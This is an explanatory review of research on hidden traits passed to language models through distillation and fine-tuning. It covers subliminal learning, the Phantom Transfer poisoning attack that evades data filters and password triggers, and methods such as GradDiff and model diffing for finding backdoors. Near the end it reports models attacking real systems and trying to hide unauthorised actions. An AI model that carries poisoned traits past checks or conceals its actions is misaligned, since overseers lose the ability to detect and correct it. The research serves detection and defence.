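Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy showed that distillation can pass on unwanted traits such as negative emotion, political censorship and a willingness to blackmail. Removing the answers that obviously displayed a trait did not always stop the student from picking it up.

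*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* lists several possible reasons. The answers left after filtering may contain mild forms of the trait that the filter missed, or they may lead the student model to adopt a whole character that has the trait. A stranger possibility is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from unrelated text. For example, a student can pick up a preference for owls from number sequences written by a teacher model that was told to love owls.

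Subliminal learning, at least, now has an internal explanation. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in two open models that the transfer happens mainly through a single vector added to the student's activations. This resembles the account of emergent misalignment in which fine-tuning moves a model along an existing direction. It also suggests why developers may not find the cause by reading the examples, since thousands of answers could each push the student slightly in the same direction without any of them mentioning an owl.

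In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic version of the problem. They instructed a teacher model to feel positively about one of four subjects (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and had it write short answers to ordinary instructions. They then removed every answer that a list of terms or a language model flagged as related to the subject. The remaining answers looked like data for training a model to be brief. For example, the answer to a question about what an API is was "A software intermediary".

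Students still developed the preference. When asked to name a favourite in some category, a Qwen student trained on the Reagan data named Reagan 96% of the time, and a Llama student 74% of the time. Students trained on clean data never did. Both teachers were Gemma models, so the effect doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting point, whereas subliminal learning with numbers usually seems to.

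None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data consistently stopped the transfer. One defence used a language model that knew the subject and exactly how the attack worked. Another used a second model to paraphrase every answer. Questioning the trained student model sometimes revealed that something was wrong, though less often when the preference appeared only after a password.

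The answers may still have contained traces of the subject. The best-informed judge removed answers such as "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a party list with "bin liners" from the British dataset, but enough of the signal remained in the answers the judge accepted.

### GradDiff

Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), used the Phantom Transfer data to test whether attribution methods could do better. Their method, GradDiff, is unsupervised, so users don't specify what to look for. It uses differences in gradients to produce a set of labelled features. A related method, ActDiff, uses activations instead.

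The results below come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI model. The experiments used Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student, with 4,000 poisoned answers. Each was paired with a clean answer to the same prompt from a teacher without the hidden preference. GradDiff's labels for the four datasets were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. ActDiff's labels were less clearly connected to the subjects.

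One plausible reason for the difference is that activations reflect everything in a text, while gradients reflect how training on that text would change the model. Even so, GradDiff found themes rather than the traits themselves. An investigator who saw "US politics" would know where to look, but not that the student had come to admire Reagan. An investigator who saw "British spelling" might reasonably decide it was harmless.

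Rosser and colleagues also tried to find the most influential answers. They used MAGIC, which calculates an example's effect through the whole training run, and a new variant called SwapMagic. For comparison, they also selected answers with a language model judge and at random. In one test, they replaced 1% of the poisoned answers with their clean twins and retrained. In another, they started with clean data and replaced half of it with poisoned answers. The table shows how often the student then mentioned the subject. After training on all the poisoned answers, the rate was 63%.

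| How the researchers chose the answers | 1% of poisoned data replaced with clean answers | 50% of clean data replaced with poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language model as judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random | 61% | 0% |

If every answer contributed equally, replacing any 1% of them should have made almost no difference, as happened with the random choice. The effect therefore seems to be concentrated in relatively few answers, although some of the clean twins may also have pushed the student away from the subject. In the second test, the half chosen by SwapMagic was enough to produce the whole effect, while a random half produced none.

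Asking a language model to read the data is still a sensible first step. Rosser and colleagues say that such judges can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents. In these experiments, a judge that knew the subject did well when the researchers replaced more of the data. It did much worse when it could choose only 1% of the data, lowering the rate by 9 percentage points compared with 32 for SwapMagic. Goodfire similarly argues that a language model reading preference pairs has to guess what another model will learn from them.

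These methods took a lot of time and computation, and Rosser and colleagues doubt that they would be easy to apply to the largest models. They also describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test. A developer with a suspicious dataset would not normally have a clean version of every answer, and might not know that the dataset contained a hidden trait.

### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

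Sometimes an investigator has no training data to search, only a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. Comparing the two models is called model diffing. Anthropic likens it to the tools programmers use to review a software update, which show the 50 lines that changed instead of all one million.

Shone and Dunlap do this one neuron at a time. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a neuron in the fine-tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the base model. This avoids the problem of matching neurons between models, which arises when researchers retrain from new random weights. Fine-tuning can change what makes a neuron fire or the vector it adds to the residual stream, and researchers can read both from the weights.

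They applied the comparison to models with planted backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminally learned traits, and it helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. A behaviour may therefore have two sources in the training data. The pretraining text would explain why the function existed, and the fine-tuning examples would explain why the model started using it in a new way.

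The same approach was useful for checking "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested on material about cyberattacks appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Models with planted behaviours may be easier to diagnose than ordinary ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text. When researchers added this change to the activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. Training on a broad mixture might not leave such an obvious trace.

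How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how hard it is to detect. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes models that were trained in different ways to have the same behaviour. Regenerating the training data by another procedure made the behaviour consistently harder to detect and changed which training methods left the clearest signs. A detection method might therefore succeed on a few planted behaviours only because researchers happened to test it on easy models.

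### A model designed for attribution

Guide Labs, an AI company, has tried to avoid having to diagnose models after the fact. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, which connects each piece of output to words in the input, concepts inside the model, and training data. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

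The concepts come from a component between the transformer layers and the final step that scores possible tokens. Because that step is linear, a token's score is exactly the sum of what the concepts and an unlabelled remainder contribute. If a concept for medicine contributes 2.0, one for formal writing 0.5 and the remainder 0.3, the token scores 2.8. An operator can lower that score by reducing the medicine concept. To train the component, the researchers labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts.

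The design seems to reduce capability only slightly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the exact sum covers only the last step, not how the transformer layers computed that a medical concept applied.

Steerling retrieves training examples similar to the output. These help developers see what the model may have learned from but, as with OLMoTrace, their similarity to the output doesn't show that they caused it.

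### What laboratories now work on

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and it measured its progress by experiment. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this change. Nanda and Rajamanoharan, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on GradDiff. Their use of Phantom Transfer fits this approach because a method can clearly fail on that task.

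Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. According to Lindsey, one of its priorities is now to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions, and investigators needed to know why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less.

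The "root cause" in these investigations is not always a training example. Lindsey writes that they often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation drove its decision, which are questions for mechanistic interpretability. But the team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, and that requires a connection to the training data.

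OpenAI has shown interest in the same kind of work. After its AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company in the summer of 2026, its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

Not everyone at Goodfire thinks the larger goal should wait. Cammarata believes researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He proposes returning to the study of neurons and circuits one by one, with AI agents running the experiments at a scale that was impossible in 2020. Unlike an investigation of a known incident, a thorough study of the network might reveal a dangerous mechanism before anyone sees its effects.

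There is less evidence for that ambition than for targeted work. Descriptions of single neurons don't yet explain how a large model makes a decision. Goodfire also found the pond stories without such an explanation, by comparing the preferred and rejected responses in each preference pair. But that comparison can find only differences between the two responses, so it would miss a mechanism that formed in pretraining and that the preference data didn't affect.
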